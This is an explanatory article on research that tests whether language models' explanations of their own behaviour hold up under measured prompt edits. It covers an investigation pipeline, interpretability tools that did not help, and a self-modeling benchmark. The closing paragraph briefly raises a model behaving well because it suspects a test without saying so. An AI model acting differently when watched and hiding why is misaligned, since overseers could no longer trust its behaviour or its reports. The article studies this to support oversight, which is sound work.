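2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and compares how often the behaviour occurs, using the same yes-or-no question for every edit.
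4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 response in 30 contained the mistake. The agent tried other names too:

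| Names of the two parameters | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 87% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

Replacing `max` alone lowers the rate by 70 percentage points and replacing `min` alone lowers it by 80, while replacing both lowers it by 83. The two names therefore behave almost like the inputs to an AND. Gemma still made the mistake more than half the time with `upper` and `lower`, which further supports the explanation because these words also suggest the limits of a range. The agent also ruled out the rest of the script as the cause, since Gemma made the mistake in 93% of responses when the prompt contained only the function.

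### From investigations to test questions

To score explanations and tools, Karvonen and colleagues turn each investigation into up to four claims of the form "this edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard results in between, where noise could easily decide the label. Some errors remain because, with 30 responses per prompt, an edit that really changes the rate by 30 points has roughly a one in ten chance of showing a change of 15 or less.

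The false claims are hard to spot because they come from edits that the agent thought were worth testing. Three filters then remove unsuitable claims:

- A judge model rates how concrete the proposed mechanism is and rejects vague ones, such as a loose association between story elements and a character's name.
- Another agent repeats the edit from a short description. If its version doesn't reproduce the result, the effect may have depended on the exact wording.
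- A judge model that doesn't know the result flags edits that changed more than one thing.

The last two filters each keep about 90% of the claims. For Gemma, applying all the filters and balancing the numbers of true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining claims are about strong effects with fairly clear causes, so they cover only part of what models do.

### Tools that read activations did not help

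Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools for interpreting a network's activations. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into features, each with a short label. A predictor model read the original prompt and response, could use one tool up to five times, and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

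The score below is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
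| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved performance. Removing the filters didn't change this for Gemma, and neither did allowing more uses of each tool. The outputs often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Using this tool also made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

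These tools have helped researchers find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, a tool can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so the predictor can already see the cause and needs to know whether it mattered. The result applies only to reading activations, because the test did not let predictors change the prompt or the activations, which would have amounted to running the experiment.

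### Training models to predict the edits

The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to read one of their own responses and say whether a given edit would change the behaviour. On new investigations, both models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, on the same scale as the table. They also became better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answers, although they weren't trained on any examples built for that test.

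The trained models did not seem to have special knowledge of themselves. After training on data about each other, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

Training the models to write full explanations gave mixed results. The larger model became better at saying whether a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one did not. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Hint tests also need cases where the hint had no effect. In one test, Opus 4.8 explained verdicts on moral dilemmas and always said the user's stated opinion had influenced them. This was correct whenever the opinion had mattered but wrong in all the other cases, so it scored 50%.

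Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, even when the experiments behind them are sound. They therefore never treat the explanations as ground truth, and they take every label in the main evaluation from a measured change in behaviour.

Another case shows how an explanation can go well beyond what was measured. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned how popular the show was. When the agent moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

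The reasoning clearly left out the show's position in the list. When the show was at the end, it was chosen 4 times out of 30, or 13%, close to the 14% expected if two shows were chosen at random. Its popularity therefore gave it no visible advantage there. Popularity could still have mattered at the start of the list, and putting an obscure show first would test that.

### Asking a model which part of its prompt mattered

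*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can predict their own behaviour. In one task, the model must predict whether an edit to the input would change its answer. For an arithmetic problem about two people's weights, the edit added a note that misstated one weight as 497 pounds instead of 498. GPT-5.5 changed its answer in 9 of 10 responses, but when asked separately, it predicted that its answer would stay the same.

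The main benchmark has nine kinds of task. For each one, the researchers subtract the score of a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer, from the model's score. The best of 18 models averaged only 0.147 above the baselines, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Training improved the average for three families of models, but again the models showed no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

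One task asks which of three components of a prompt matters most. The researchers remove each component in turn and compare the new responses with the original ones. The flip rate here is the share of comparisons in which the answer differs, and the component with the highest flip rate is the correct choice.

In one example, Kalinda and her mother are doing a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda places four pieces a minute and her mother places two, and the model has to say how many hours they will need. The prompt also tells the model to answer with a smaller number than the calculation gives. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored that instruction and answered "1" all five times. Removing the request for hours changed all five answers, usually to 60. Removing the number of pieces and the speeds changed one answer, and removing the instruction to give a smaller number changed none.

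The request for hours was therefore the correct answer. Opus 4.7 chose the instruction it had ignored, which was a real mistake. But the flip rates also make the puzzle's size and the speeds look unimportant, even though both are needed to calculate the time. Without those numbers, the model guessed, and four of its five guesses happened to be 1.

### A correct label that names the wrong cause

Repeated instructions can make the label itself misleading. Take this prompt: *Give the total in cents. A ladder costs €40 plus a €5 deposit, and a rope costs €12. Leave out the deposit. What is the total price? The answer must be in cents.* Suppose the three components are the first instruction about cents ($A$), the second one ($B$) and the instruction about the deposit ($C$). With invented results, ten responses to each version might give:

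| Removed | Answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5200 ten times | |
| $A$ | 5200 ten times | 0 |
| $B$ | 5200 ten times | 0 |
| $C$ | 5200 eight times, 5700 twice | 0.2 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 52 ten times | 1 |

The benchmark removes only one component at a time, so it would never include the last row. It would treat $C$ as the correct answer, because removing $C$ changes more answers than removing $A$ or $B$. That answer describes the behaviour accurately but is wrong about the causes, since the instructions about cents determine the form of every answer and $C$ affects only a few. A model that named $A$ because it was following the request for cents would be marked wrong.

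If the program that divides the prompt put both instructions about cents in one component, removing that component would change every answer. The label would then be correct in both senses.

The number of responses per version also matters. By default, the benchmark uses one, and if several components tie, it accepts any of them. With the rates in this example, a single response without $C$ would still be 5200 eight times out of ten. In those cases, all three components would tie at zero, and any choice would count as correct.

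The wording of the question can also change which answer is right. Zeng and colleagues normally ask which component "most influenced" the answer, but in one variant they ask which removal would change it most. For the prompt about cents, $C$ is the right answer only to the question about removal. Six models scored almost the same with both wordings, 0.81 and 0.82. This may be because prompts like this are rare in the benchmark, or because the models don't distinguish between the two questions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record what a model does, not the internal mechanism behind it.

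### Should measured edits count as the ground truth?

Measured edits have a big advantage over opinions about an explanation because anyone with access to the model can rerun them. An edit's result also doesn't depend on who proposed it, so a weak investigator may miss interesting edits but can't change the results of the ones it tries. Karvonen and colleagues found that a less capable investigator measured outcomes just as validly as Opus for less than a tenth of the cost. The results do still depend on the model that judges whether each response shows the behaviour.

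The main objection is that an explanation can score well by predicting only the edits that someone chose to run. Two people might explain the 5200 in the example like this:

- The model follows the request for cents, and either instruction is enough.
- The model would have used cents anyway, so neither instruction matters.

Both explanations predict that removing $A$ alone or $B$ alone will change nothing, so they would get the same perfect score on those edits, although the second is false. Removing both instructions is the only test in the table that distinguishes them.

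Single edits can also make a true explanation look false. For example, when two instructions each ask for an answer in cents, someone might say that the model answered in cents because of the first. The model may well have used that instruction, but removing it might not change the answer, because the second is still there. A test that assumes removing a cause must change the output would then mark the explanation wrong. An explanation can avoid this problem by stating what should happen when each instruction is missing and when both are.

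Chen, Zhong and colleagues accept that their scores depend on which inputs they generate, and they recommend choosing inputs that suit the intended use. A developer who wants to fix the mistake about `randomNum` needs to know what the model does with other parameter names. Someone investigating why a model refused a patient's question needs to test edits to that patient's prompt. In both cases, the test is more demanding if the tester reads the explanation first and then chooses edits for which a rival explanation predicts a different output.

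Predicting the result of an edit has little value in itself when anyone can run the edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat their test as a stand-in for questions that prompt edits can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but never said so. A method that accurately predicts the results of measurable edits deserves some trust on those questions. The amount of trust depends on how similar the two kinds of question are, and CHIVE's filters tend to select behaviours with clear causes in the prompt.
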